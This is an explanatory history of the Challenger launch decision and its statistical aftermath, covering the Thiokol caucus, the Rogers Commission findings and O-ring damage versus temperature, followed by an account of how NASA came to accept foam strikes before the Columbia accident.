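At about 10:30 Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line so that Thiokol could discuss the matter. Accounts differ on whether NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider. McDonald first said that Thiokol "was directed to reassess all the data", and later that NASA had asked it to. Mulloy denied that anyone had directed Thiokol to do so. Lund recalled that Marshall had rejected Thiokol's reasoning and asked it to consider some other thoughts. In every account, Thiokol's managers went into the caucus knowing that Marshall did not accept their recommendation.

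McDonald had also made a comment that helped the case for launching, although he said he had not meant it to. He told the conference that cold was bad for both rings but worse for the primary, because the secondary was already on the correct side of its groove. He said Thiokol should consider this when choosing a minimum temperature. Hardy took this as support for a launch. Mason said it reminded the group in Utah to look again at the secondary ring, which they had neglected. McDonald told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that it was "a good news-bad news comment", because the secondary ring was in the better position at any temperature but would also work less well in the cold. He agreed that he had not told the conference outright that he opposed the launch.

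The caucus lasted about half an hour. About ten engineers sat with four managers: Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins, the general manager of Thiokol's space division. According to Boisjoly, Mason opened by saying that they had to make a management decision.

The group reviewed the erosion data again. Mason compared the 0.125 inches that a ring could lose in the laboratory and still seal with 0.038 inches, which he called the worst erosion Thiokol had seen. He concluded that the primary ring could lose more than three times that much and still seal. But the second shuttle flight had caused 0.053 inches of erosion, which reduces the margin to less than two and a half times. The comparison also concerned how much rubber the ring could lose, while the engineers were asking whether the ring would get into position in time to seal.

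Boisjoly and Thompson argued against changing the recommendation. Thompson put a pad of paper in front of the managers and sketched the joint to explain the problem again, but stopped when he saw that he was not getting through. Boisjoly then showed them photographs of the soot from 51-C and 61-A and argued that anyone could see the difference temperature had made. He also gave up when nobody seemed to be listening.

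Mason could see that the group would not agree. By Boisjoly's account, he repeated that they had to make a management decision and told Lund "to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". The four managers decided among themselves. Mason explained their reasoning to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident on 14 February. He said nobody thought the seals would fail at 50°F, so the question was how far below 53°F it was reasonable to go, and they had no firm data on that and had to rely on judgment. They thought the primary ring would probably seal, and that if it did not, the secondary would.

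Lund's change of mind mattered most, because he ran the engineering department and had presented the advice against launching less than two hours earlier. He and Mason remembered a calm discussion of the facts. When Rogers asked why he had changed his position, Lund said the group had slipped into trying to prove that the motor would fail, and could not do it.

The number of engineers who disagreed is uncertain, because nobody took a vote. Mason guessed that five or six would have called the launch too great a departure from experience. Lund guessed that about as many were on the other side, but described the figure as "very estimated". He also said that Jack Kapp, the manager who had countersigned Boisjoly's memo in 1985, told him afterwards that he would have made the same decision. Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favor of launching, before or during the caucus. Thompson said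 that none of the 24 or 25 people who worked for him would have supported launching, though Mason objected that most of them had not known there was an issue.

Both accounts could be true if some engineers were willing to go along with the launch but did not say so. There is less doubt about who knew most about the seals. When Richard Feynman asked for Thiokol's best seal experts, Lund ranked Boisjoly and Thompson highest, and both had opposed the launch throughout.

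### McDonald at Kennedy

While the Utah group talked, McDonald argued with Mulloy and Reinartz in Houston's conference room at Kennedy. He told them he could understand why NASA objected to a limit of 53°F, but not how it could accept a recommendation to fly below 40°F when Reinartz himself had said that the motor was qualified only down to 40°F. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the propellant. McDonald thought this made no sense, because the propellant was so massive and well insulated that the motor could sit for hours at 100 degrees below zero while the propellant's average temperature fell by only a few degrees. The seals, near the outside, would be frozen long before the propellant reached its limit.

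McDonald also asked why NASA could not wait until the afternoon, when he expected temperatures of 48 to 50°F. Somebody told him that managers had considered and rejected this because of poor visibility at one of the emergency landing sites across the Atlantic. McDonald said that if anything went wrong, he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a launch outside the conditions the motor was qualified for.

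At about 11 p.m. Thiokol came back on the line. Kilminster said that the effects of cold were a concern but the data were inconclusive, and read out the reasons for launching. By Mason's account, someone asked Lund, Wiggins and Kilminster individually whether they agreed, and they did. Reinartz then asked whether anyone on the line disagreed or had anything to add. Nobody spoke, including McDonald, who was in the room with Reinartz, and Boisjoly, who had listened to Kilminster in the room in Utah and thought his reasons were partly wrong.

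Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing. McDonald told Mulloy that he would not sign it, so it would have to come from the plant. Mulloy later said that Kilminster signed all such documents, but McDonald thought it was unusual that he himself had not signed this one.

After the call ended at about 11:15, McDonald tried again, giving the NASA managers two more reasons besides the O-rings to stop the launch. Ice was forming on the pad, and the ships that were supposed to recover the boosters were heading for shore through 30-foot seas. He said that if he were the launch director, he would cancel. The managers replied that these matters were not his responsibility, but that they would pass them on in an advisory capacity.

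Kilminster's fax arrived at about 11:45. He conceded most of what the engineers had said: the O-rings would be harder, they would take longer to seat, and more gas might get past the primary ring before it sealed. He then gave the two reassurances from the caucus, the threefold erosion margin and the secondary ring, and concluded that Challenger's motors would "not be significantly different" from those of 51-C, the flight with the worst blow-by Thiokol had ever found. He also wrote that the O-rings would be 20 degrees colder than on 51-C, but later told the Commission that the figure should have been 25.

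### Why nobody told Aldrich or Moore

Reinartz was the only person in the conference who normally reported to Aldrich at Level II, and through him to Jesse Moore at Level I. When a commissioner asked whether he was the one who had decided not to take the matter to Level II, Reinartz answered, "That is correct, sir."

Reinartz and Mulloy both said they had not told Aldrich because the booster was a Level III responsibility and Level III had resolved the problem. They said they had broken no launch criterion and needed no waiver. Project managers settled many such questions about the orbiter, tank and boosters without telling Aldrich. Reinartz said he would have gone to Aldrich, at Level II, if Thiokol had held to its advice not to launch. Under this approach, Aldrich would learn of a dispute only if it ended in a recommendation not to launch.

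The claim that the launch broke no criterion was questionable that night, because NASA required the air temperature at launch to be at least 31°F and the forecast for 9:38 a.m. was 26°F. McDonald, who did not know about the limit that night, later pointed this out to the Commission. It was 36°F when Challenger lifted off two hours late, so NASA did not break the limit, but the managers in the conference were discussing a launch at 26°F. Aldrich did not accept that the rules allowed Marshall to keep the matter to itself. He testified that program requirements called for projects to report critical problems to Level II, and through him to Level I.

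Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 that night to tell him that the recovery ships would be some 40 miles from where the boosters came down. Mulloy had to report the rough weather in the recovery area because it was outside a written launch criterion, although only an advisory one. He warned that NASA would probably lose the boosters' parachutes and nose sections. McDonald recalled their value as around a million dollars. Aldrich asked whether the ships were safe and decided to go ahead. They also talked about ice on the pad, but neither Mulloy nor Reinartz mentioned the O-rings.

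McDonald came in with the fax during this call and heard part of it. He assumed they had discussed the O-rings while he was waiting at the machine. If he had known they hadn't, he might have called Aldrich himself, though that would have meant bypassing his customer and his own superiors.

Under the system of written limits, Aldrich therefore heard that the parachutes might be lost but not that the shuttle might be. Thiokol's complaint was about the temperature of the seals, for which nobody had written a criterion, and Mulloy cited the lack of one as a reason not to report the complaint.

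At about 5 a.m. Lucas arrived at the launch control center and asked Mulloy and Reinartz what had happened. They told him that some people at Thiokol had been concerned about the cold, that the two organizations had discussed it thoroughly, and that everyone now agreed to launch. They showed him Kilminster's fax. Lucas testified at one point that he knew only that Thiokol "had raised a concern", but then said he had learned that morning that some people there had first advised against launching below 53°F. Rogers asked whether he would have taken a different view if he had known that Thiokol's engineers were opposed "almost to a man", and Lucas said he would have objected.

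Mulloy regarded this conversation as taking the issue to a higher level. Major General Donald Kutyna, a member of the Commission, objected that if Mulloy had just argued with Boeing for two hours about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would surely at least mention it to the pilot. Lucas was Mulloy's and Reinartz's superior at Marshall, but he was not in the launch approval chain. He saw Moore and Aldrich that morning and did not raise the issue, because he thought it was closed and because reporting to Aldrich was Reinartz's job.

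At about 8 a.m. Lovingood told Jack Lee, Marshall's deputy director, that Thiokol had first advised against launching and then changed its mind. At 9 a.m. the Mission Management Team met and spent its time discussing the ice. Moore, Aldrich, Lucas and Reinartz then spent much of the morning in the same part of the control center. Twenty minutes before launch, and again nine minutes before, Aldrich and Moore asked each project whether it was ready, but nobody mentioned the seals.

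Moore, Aldrich, launch director Gene Thomas and Kennedy director Richard Smith told the Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Aldrich said that if he had known, he would have reviewed the question in detail at his own level, but he could not say what he and Moore would have decided.

### What the Commission found

The Rogers Commission concluded that there was a serious flaw in how NASA and Thiokol had decided to launch. It found that the launch probably would not have taken place when it did if the readiness reviews had clearly stated the growing doubts about the joint, which most of Thiokol's engineers and at least some of Marshall's shared. This is a judgment about what Moore and Aldrich would have done, and it goes somewhat further than Aldrich did. But it covers the whole history of erosion as well as that evening's argument, and a manager who learned of both at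 once would have had far more reason to delay.

The Commission also found that waiving launch constraints, as Mulloy had done six times in a row, appeared to have come at the expense of safety. It was troubled by Marshall's apparent tendency "to contain potentially serious problems" and solve them internally. Reinartz's decision not to call Aldrich is the clearest example from that night, although Marshall had discussed the joint's problems in reviews at headquarters in 1985.

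The Commission ended its chapter on the launch decision by finding that Thiokol's management had reversed its position "at the urging of Marshall", against the views of its engineers, to accommodate a major customer. The evidence for the urging is good. Lund said he had never had such a reaction from Marshall before, and McDonald told the Commission that he had felt pressure from NASA officials. The commercial motive is harder to establish. Thiokol had business at stake, and McDonald had been at Marshall the week before to negotiate a further contract. But Mason said that Hardy's and Mulloy's remarks had made little difference to him and had probably affected lower-level engineers more than managers. He and Lund both described the decision as a judgment about the evidence. The chapter quoted no Thiokol manager who said that he had acted to please NASA. The Commission inferred the motive from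 how quickly the company changed its advice after its customer objected.

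## Did the flight data support the engineers' advice not to launch?

During the telephone conference, Thiokol's engineers based their argument mostly on the blow-by on flight 51-C, at 53°F, and someone replied that 61-A had also had blow-by, at 75°F. Jerald Mason told the Rogers Commission that before Thiokol's managers decided to recommend a launch, they discussed being unable to show a direct correlation between temperature and blow-by.

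### The two flights

Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002), in *Representation and Misrepresentation*, argued that 61-A supported the engineers. Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, so the paper is partly advocacy, but it describes the evidence in more detail than the testimony does. The soot on 61-A covered an arc of only 30 to 40 degrees, at most half of what Boisjoly had seen in either joint of 51-C. Thiokol's bench test of squeezed O-rings had also suggested some leakage at 75°F. On this reading, the engineers expected a little blow-by at 75°F and much more at 53°F, which matched what they found on 61-A and 51-C.

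The paper concedes that two flights make a weak argument, and that on formal grounds nobody should have used them to predict the result at 29°F. It says the engineers were applying a different rule, to avoid unusual risk. A launch 24 degrees colder than any before it was an unusual risk, whether or not they could say how large.

The paper also accepts some evidence against the engineers' advice, from the four cold test firings that Lawrence Mulloy had cited. It argues that a test firing strains the joints more than a flight does, because a motor strapped down on its side bounces and sags out of round throughout its two-minute burn. It therefore treats the firings as evidence that the seals could hold below 53°F. The engineers gave more weight to the flight results.

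### All the flights

The Rogers Commission found that the managers had compared only flights with damaged O-rings. The table below covers the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA recovered. Its joint temperatures come from the National Research Council's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, an appendix to a 1988 audit of NASA's risk methods. "Damage" means erosion, blow-by or excessive heating of an O-ring in a field joint.

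| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63°F | 4: 51-C (53°F), 41-B (57°F), 61-C (58°F), 41-C (63°F) | 0 |
| 66 to 70°F | 2: STS-2 and 41-D (both 70°F) | 8 |
| 72 to 75°F | 1: 61-A (75°F) | 3 |
| 76 to 81°F | 0 | 5 |

The middle column alone has no obvious pattern. Of the seven flights with damage, the coldest and the warmest each had two damaged joints, and the other five had one each. But that column shows only how bad the damage was on flights that had some. How often damage happened at a given temperature also depends on the number of undamaged flights, all of which were at 66°F or above.

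All four flights launched below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 launched above it. (The Commission counted three of 20 because it included a flight whose boosters sank.) If temperature had made no difference and the seven damaged flights had fallen at random among the 23, the four coldest flights would all have been damaged about once in 250 times. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the 65°F dividing line was chosen after looking at the data. The Commission called damage "almost a certainty" below 65°F, a strong conclusion to draw from four flights, one of which (41-C) had only signs of heat on a ring.

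The leak check was a rival explanation for the damage, because all four cold flights came after NASA had raised the check's pressure in the field joints to 200 pounds per square inch. But 11 warm flights had also had the 200-pound check, and only two of them had damage. The National Research Council fitted a model with both temperature and leak-check pressure to the erosion data. Temperature had a statistically significant effect and pressure did not. The Council called this "curious", because investigators had blamed the leak check for the erosion.

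The link between cold and field-joint damage was easy to miss for anyone who looked at nozzle and field joints together. Five flights in 1985, at 67 to 76°F, had eroded O-rings in their nozzle joints but no damage in their field joints. A NASA tally that combined flights at all temperatures counted erosion in 6 of 171 field joints, which made it seem rare. On the four cold flights, 5 of the 24 primary field-joint O-rings had some damage (21 percent), compared with 4 of 114 on the warm flights (under 4 percent).

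### What the data implied for 31°F

In 1989 three statisticians, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, published a reanalysis in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. Cherry, in *Challenger*, a University of Waterloo teaching handout, reprints their introduction. They wrote that the most important question that night was how likely a catastrophic failure of a field joint would be at 31°F. (Thiokol had calculated 29°F for the O-rings.)

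They used logistic regression, a method that estimates the chance of a yes-or-no event from a measured quantity and keeps the answer between 0 and 1. Simonoff (1999), in *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger*, works through a fit of this kind to the 23 flights, with six primary field-joint rings on each:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(5.085 − 0.1156 × T))

Here T is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit and p is the chance that any one ring suffers damage. Each extra degree of warmth cuts the odds of damage by about 11 percent. The formula gives these results:

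| Temperature | 5.085 − 0.1156 × T | Chance of damage per ring | Expected damaged rings out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75°F | −3.585 | 0.027 | 0.2 |
| 53°F | −1.042 | 0.261 | 1.6 |
| 31°F | 1.501 | 0.818 | 4.9 |

Flight 61-A fits this model badly because it had two damaged rings when the formula predicts almost none. When Simonoff left it out, the estimate for 31°F rose from 0.82 to 0.96. He noted that its rings had let gas past, which is called blow-by, but had not eroded. That is a poor reason to exclude the flight, since the engineers feared blow-by most, so 0.82 is the fairer estimate. Flight 61-A also had a great deal of influence on the argument that night. Cherry wonders whether people would have read the damaged flights correctly if it had had only one damaged ring.

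These figures are extrapolations, because no shuttle had flown with its joints below 53°F. The data cover a range of 28 degrees, and 31°F lies 22 degrees below it. The National Research Council made a similar calculation and put the chance of erosion at 0.95 per ring, with a 90 percent interval from about 0.5 to 1, but warned that extrapolating so far "introduces considerable uncertainty". The exact numbers are therefore not very reliable. But even the bottom of that interval implies damage to about half the rings, compared with two of six on 51-C. Rubber also stiffens as it cools, so there was no physical reason to expect the trend to reverse. The engineers had themselves pointed to the lack of data when they advised NASA not to fly outside its experience.

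A damaged ring does not necessarily destroy a shuttle. To get from erosion to the loss of the vehicle, the National Research Council multiplied a chain of probabilities for one joint:

- Hot gas erodes the primary ring: 0.95.
- Gas also blows past that ring: 0.292, from 7 cases in 24.
- The gas erodes the secondary ring: 0.286, from 2 cases in 7.
- The eroded secondary ring fails: unknown, because it had never happened.

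The Council assumed that a joint which failed completely would destroy the vehicle. The first three numbers multiply to about 0.08. If the unknown last number were one in four, the chance of losing the shuttle to a failure in any of its six field joints would be about 11 percent. The Council's interval for that case, which allows for the small samples, ran from 1 to 12 percent. The Council presented the calculation only to illustrate the method.

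Dalal and his co-authors estimated the risk of a catastrophic joint failure as at least 13 percent at 31°F, compared with about 2 percent if NASA had waited for 60°F. By these estimates, Challenger was still much more likely to survive than not. The flight data available on 27 January could have shown that waiting for a warmer day would greatly reduce the risk, though they could not have proved that the seals would fail.

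### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

Edward Tufte, who writes about displaying statistical information, blamed the engineers' charts. In *Visual Explanations* (1997) he pointed out that the 13 charts Thiokol prepared for the conference gave temperatures for only two of the earlier flights. He drew the chart he thought they should have sent, which plots a damage score against temperature. The score adds up each flight's erosion, heating and blow-by, weighted by severity. Flight 51-C scores 11 and 61-A scores 4. Tufte thought the engineers had the right theory but failed to display it, and that with the correct chart "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather". Others, such as the software design website AskTog, have gone further and stated that the chart would have saved the astronauts.

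Robison and colleagues replied that the engineers could not have plotted O-ring damage against temperature because they knew the O-ring temperatures for only two flights, 51-C and 61-A. In September 1985 Boisjoly had listed launch-day air temperatures among the information the team needed, but he received nothing on the list. Air temperatures alone would not have been enough. When 51-C launched, the air was at 64°F but the O-rings were at 53°F because the shuttle had stood in the cold for days, so someone would have had to calculate the joint temperature separately for each flight.

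This reply also casts doubt on part of the official account. The Rogers Commission described managers comparing all the damaged flights by temperature, and Dalal and his co-authors wrote that a plot of those flights played an important part in the discussion. According to Simonoff, nobody made that comparison during the call, and two Thiokol employees produced it afterwards to illustrate the reasoning. Witnesses who testified about the call mentioned the temperatures of 51-C and 61-A, and Tufte found only those two in the charts. The people on the call were probably arguing about two flights rather than seven.

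Robison and colleagues also argued, less convincingly, that Tufte's damage score measured the wrong thing because the engineers were worried about blow-by. Blow-by was what worried Boisjoly, but only two flights had ever had it in a field joint, one of the four cold flights and one of the 19 warm ones. On that measure alone, the flight record gives the engineers much less support. There is also a case for counting erosion as a warning, because the National Research Council found blow-by in 29 percent of the field-joint rings that had eroded and in fewer than 2 percent of those that had not.

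They also accused Tufte of mixing air temperatures with O-ring temperatures. But he labeled his axis as the temperature of the field joints, and the Commission's 1986 report had listed a joint temperature for every flight. If he used that list, his chart was consistent. Their history of the damage omits 41-B and 41-C, two of the four cold flights, which makes the link between damage and temperature look weaker than it was.

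Tufte's chart would have answered the objection about 61-A and given Thiokol's managers the correlation they said they lacked. Marshall would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so the chart only had to keep four managers in Utah from changing their minds, and it might well have done so. But it would not have answered Mulloy's argument about the secondary ring or Mason's about the erosion margin, and Tufte was too sure that it would have stopped the launch. He was also unfair to blame the engineers, because after Thiokol's warning about cold in February 1985, both organizations had eleven months to calculate 23 temperatures and compare them with inspection records they already had.

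### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Richard Feynman wrote his own assessment of the shuttle's reliability, which the Rogers Commission printed as Appendix F of its report. He found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100, while its managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expect to lose only one.

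Feynman estimated that a mature solid rocket fails about once in 50 firings. He thought that great care might bring this below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably unachievable. Each shuttle had two solid rocket boosters, so the risk to the vehicle was twice as high. NASA officials objected that these figures came from unmanned rockets, and that with a crew aboard "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials described a difference in philosophy between using numerical probabilities and using engineering judgment. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989), NASA's resistance to numerical risk analysis contributed to the accident. The article quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying "Statistics don't count for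 anything".

Feynman's main objection was that NASA took "the acceptance and success of these flights" as evidence of safety. *Reflections on safety* (2024), an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer, quotes the passage. The designers had not expected any erosion or blow-by, so these were signs that the joint was not working as intended and that the problem could be worse next time.

A shuttle with a 1 in 100 chance of being lost on each flight would complete 24 flights without an accident nearly four times in five, and one with a 1 in 25 chance would do so more than a third of the time. The 24 successes that Mulloy cited on the night before the launch were therefore almost no evidence for the managers' figure over the engineers'. The shuttle went on to fly 135 missions and was lost on two of them, or one in 67.5, which is close to the engineers' estimate. If the managers had been right,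 the chance of losing two would have been about one in a million.

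## How did foam strikes come to be accepted, and what part did the schedule play?

NASA's original rules for the shuttle did not allow the kind of debris that destroyed Columbia. According to *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), part two of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, designers had to prevent every part of the shuttle from shedding ice or debris that could endanger the crew. A stricter rule allowed no debris from the external tank's critical zone except material that wore away normally in the heat of the climb.

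The orbiter's designers expected nothing sizable to hit it, so they gave it a delicate heat shield. The tiles and the carbon panels along the front of the wings were required to withstand an impact of only 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a nickel dropped from six and a half inches.

NASA needed the foam because without it thick ice would have formed on the tank and could have broken off at launch. Machines sprayed an inch or two of foam over large areas of the tank, and workers built up thicker pieces by hand, including the bipod ramps.

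### How much foam came off

On the first shuttle flight, in April 1981, debris damaged Columbia so badly that technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said they would have had difficulty clearing the shuttle to fly if they had known how much debris the tank would shed.

The strikes continued for 22 years. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found photographic evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions for which it had images. On the other 48 missions, including 34 with no images, it inferred foam loss from damage to the orbiter's underside. Orbiters returned with an average of 143 divots in their tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across. The Board attributed most of this damage to foam, though ice, launch pad debris and objects in orbit caused some of it.

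Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp. It lost foam on at least seven of the 113 flights, or about one in ten of the 72 on which cameras had a good enough view of it. Nobody has confirmed a loss from the right ramp, which a liquid oxygen line partly shields from the airflow. Five of the seven losses were on Columbia. The Board at first thought NASA should have noticed this pattern, but later decided that camera coverage probably explained it, since images showed the ramp on 26 of Columbia's 28 flights but only 14 of Discovery's 30.

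| Flight | Foam missing from the left bipod ramp | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Logged an anomaly, closed after tile repairs |
| STS-32R, January 1990 | Part of a larger patch, up to 28 inches across | Logged an anomaly, closed after a theory about trapped gas |
| STS-50, June 1992 | 26 by 10 inches | Logged two anomalies, closed on conflicting grounds |
| STS-52, October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | Did not notice |
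| STS-62, March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | Did not notice |
| STS-112, October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Assigned an "action" |
| STS-107, January 2003 | The piece that breached Columbia's wing | Logged an anomaly |

NASA found the losses on STS-52 and STS-62 only when the Board asked it to go back through its pictures after the accident.

### From threat to maintenance

Managers were still worried about foam in the early 1980s. In 1986 Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, cited the problem to the Rogers Commission as an example of how well the program handled risk. Pieces as large as a foot by half a foot had damaged an orbiter's underside, and a camera on the next flight confirmed that they came from the tank. Managers had then discussed how much damage they could accept, and Rockwell, which built the orbiter, had rightly been very conservative. Aldrich gave this example to answer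 the charge that NASA had learned to live with a different known flaw, but NASA was learning to live with foam damage too.

Before 2002, NASA logged every loss of bipod foam it noticed as an in-flight anomaly, so a project had to resolve it or show that it was harmless before the next launch. In practice, this requirement was easy to meet. After STS-7, the orbiter project repaired the tiles and reported the matter closed, and the readiness papers did not mention correcting the foam. After STS-32R, engineers blamed gas trapped under the foam and poked small holes to vent it. Tests after the Columbia accident indicated that the main explanations of this kind did not hold under real launch conditions. Technicians also cut open ramps on tanks that had not flown and found hidden flaws in the foam.

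STS-50 returned with the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history, a gouge 9 inches by 4.5 inches. Two offices logged it separately. The Integration Office at Johnson closed its record of the anomaly two days before the next flight, calling the damage an "accepted flight risk" in Integrated Hazard Report 37. The External Tank Project at Marshall closed its own by saying that foam loss was "not a flight or safety issue". The two offices therefore disagreed about whether foam loss was dangerous.

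Foam loss did not meet NASA's own definition of either an "accepted risk" or "not a safety-of-flight issue". An accepted risk was a threat that NASA understood, could not completely eliminate and thought unlikely to recur. A problem was not a safety-of-flight issue if NASA understood it and knew that it did not threaten the crew or vehicle. After two flights in 1993, managers also called foam damage "in-family", meaning that NASA had seen, analyzed and understood the problem before. All three labels required an understanding of the problem, but engineers did not know why the foam came off, and they had little reason to think it unlikely to recur.

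Foam damage was easy to treat as routine because technicians repaired tiles after every flight anyway, and NASA had budgeted for the work from the start. From about 1990, managers described foam as a "turnaround" issue, meaning part of getting the orbiter ready for its next flight. In March 1992 NASA launched STS-45 with the foam anomaly from the previous mission still open. In 1997 STS-87 returned with 308 hits, and NASA classed the damage as outside its experience. The tank project sanded down the foam and added vent holes over the next nine missions, all of which flew with the anomaly open. Managers then closed the anomaly because shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level", which the Board noted was the level before STS-87.

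Two other flights had shown that debris could seriously damage an orbiter, although investigators could not identify foam as the cause in either case. During the launch of STS-27R in December 1988, material from a booster's nose cap hit Atlantis, made 707 dents and knocked off a tile. The crew's commander, Robert "Hoot" Gibson, said the orbiter looked as if a shotgun had hit it. By chance, the missing tile had covered a thick aluminum plate over an antenna, and he later told the Board that the heat of re-entry might otherwise have burned through. On STS-45, something gouged one of the carbon panels on the front of the right wing, which showed that these panels could be damaged. NASA decided the cause was "most likely orbital debris", although its safety office was still expressing concern two days before the next launch.

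NASA also had an estimate of the danger from Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck, who calculated in 1990 that tile failures would destroy an orbiter about once in 1,000 missions. Debris accounted for about 40 percent of this risk. They also found that 15 percent of the tile area carried about 85 percent of the risk, so NASA could have concentrated on protecting those places. NASA wrote to praise the work, but the Board thought the agency had not made full use of it. The estimate did not cover the carbon panels that failed on Columbia.

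### The decision after STS-112

On 7 October 2002, 33 seconds into Atlantis's flight STS-112, a corner of the left bipod ramp came off and hit the ring that attached one of the boosters to the tank, leaving a hole 4 inches wide and 3 inches deep in the ring's insulation. In SpaceRef's *Transcript of NASA Press Conference with Linda Hamm*, one panel member explained that nobody had told the crew because the foam "didn't hit the Orbiter" and would not affect the rest of the mission. That was a fair reason not to trouble the astronauts during the flight, but the next piece of foam could hit the orbiter.

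The Intercenter Photo Working Group, the engineers who reviewed launch images, recommended classifying the foam loss as an in-flight anomaly. The Program Requirements Control Board, chaired by shuttle program manager Ron Dittemore, rejected the recommendation and gave the External Tank Project an "action" to find the root cause and propose a fix. Linda Ham, who would chair the Mission Management Team during Columbia's last flight, also attended the meeting.

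The action nominally required more than repairing the damage, which had been enough to close the anomaly after STS-7. But a project did not have to deal with an action before the next launch, as it did with an anomaly. The panel first asked for an answer by 5 December, although NASA planned to launch STS-113 on 10 November. It then allowed the deadline to move until after the planned return of STS-107. NASA would therefore fly twice before it expected to know why the foam had come off.

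Because the STS-112 foam loss was labeled only as an open action, program rules did not require reviewers to discuss it, and the Flight Readiness Review documents for STS-107 did not mention it.

### The argument for flying STS-113

Managers discussed the foam at the Flight Readiness Review for STS-113 on 31 October 2002. Jerry Smelser, the External Tank Project manager, presented two slides.

| Claim on the slides | Weakness |
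|---|---|
| Foam loss has never been a safety-of-flight issue | Engineers treated it as a serious danger in 1981, and Hazard Report 37 classed it as an accepted risk |
| More than 100 tanks have flown, with only three documented bipod losses | NASA knew of three before STS-112, which made four. Its pictures contained two more, and it had usable views of the ramp on only about 70 flights |
| Foam has not caused safety-of-flight damage in 112 flights | Past luck does not explain where the next piece will hit |
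| Neither the ramp's design nor the way workers made it has changed for about 60 tanks | False: NASA had changed the design, starting with tank 76 |
| Workers with over 20 years' experience applied the foam, using validated methods | This was also true of tank 115, which had just lost its foam on STS-112 |
| Inspection and handling have not changed | Whatever went wrong on tank 115 could therefore go wrong again |
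| The probability of a loss is no higher or lower than before | It was therefore just as high as before |
| The tank is safe to fly, with no added risk | This assumes that the existing risk was acceptable, and nobody had shown that it was |

Even without the factual mistakes, Smelser's argument would have shown only that the danger had not grown. The people reviewing whether to fly needed to know how large it was.

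At the same review, the headquarters safety office estimated a 99 percent probability that the next flight would not lose foam from the same area. The office had counted losses over 61 flights, starting after STS-50, which excluded all three earlier losses that NASA knew about. It also gave the left and right ramps equal weight, although only the left one had ever lost foam. One loss among 122 ramps is 0.8 percent, which is probably where the 99 percent came from. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the calculation "sleight-of-hand".

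The head of safety at headquarters questioned both Smelser's case and Hazard Report 37. After some discussion, the managers agreed to call foam an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue". In doing so, they conceded that foam could endanger the orbiter, but NASA signed the certificate for STS-113 without altering the tank or updating the hazard report. Its procedures required a new hazard analysis when engineers changed a design, but not when a part performed unexpectedly in flight.

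### The chance of another loss

If each flight has a 99 percent chance of keeping its foam, two flights have about a 98 percent chance of both keeping it (0.99 × 0.99) and a 2 percent chance of at least one loss. The chance of loss estimated from the photographic record is much higher. The last column below assumes that every flight had the same independent chance of losing foam.

| Basis for the estimate | Chance of a loss per flight | Chance of at least one loss on STS-113 and STS-107 |
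|---|---|---|
| Headquarters safety office | 1% | 2% |
| The four losses NASA knew about, in 71 flights | 5.6% | 11% |
| All six losses in NASA's pictures by then, in 71 flights | 8.5% | 16% |
| All seven losses, including STS-107, in 72 flights | 9.7% | 18% |

The bottom row uses the Board's count, which includes the accident itself. The second row is the fairest test of the managers because they could have calculated its figure on the day of the review. That figure is between five and six times the safety office's. Nobody knows whether STS-113 lost any foam, because NASA launched it at night and got no pictures.

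The danger from lost foam depended on the size of the piece, when it came off and where it went. Foam is so light that the air slows it almost at once, and the orbiter runs into it. The piece that hit Columbia struck at about 545 miles an hour. Every orbiter landed safely after the six earlier losses of bipod foam.

This record reassured managers, but six safe landings do not rule out a serious danger. If one bipod loss in ten were fatal, six in a row would still be harmless a little more than half the time (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53). At the table's 8.5 percent rate of bipod loss, the chance of losing an orbiter over the next two flights would have been about 1 in 60. The one in ten is only an illustration. NASA had no figure of its own because it had never worked out what a large piece of foam would do to a wing.

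### The date

While managers were discussing the foam, they were trying to meet a deadline of 19 February 2004 for launching Node 2, a module for the International Space Station.

The deadline came from a budget dispute. When George W. Bush became president in January 2001, the station was $4 billion over its projected cost. His administration limited it to a smaller design, called "U.S. Core Complete", with a crew of three. Node 2 would finish the American part and allow Europe and Japan to attach their laboratories. In November 2001 Sean O'Keefe, the deputy director of the White House budget office, told Congress that NASA would have about two years to prove it could manage the program, or the station would grow no further. A week later Bush nominated him to run NASA. The agency had also accepted a limit of four shuttle flights a year to save money, and the shuttle program calculated that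 at this rate it could launch Node 2 by 19 February 2004.

The shuttle program had little room to absorb delays. Its budget had lost 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade. The *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts* (2003) explain that from 1994 the White House budget office made NASA pay for any space station cost overruns from its human space flight budget, where the shuttle was the only other large program.

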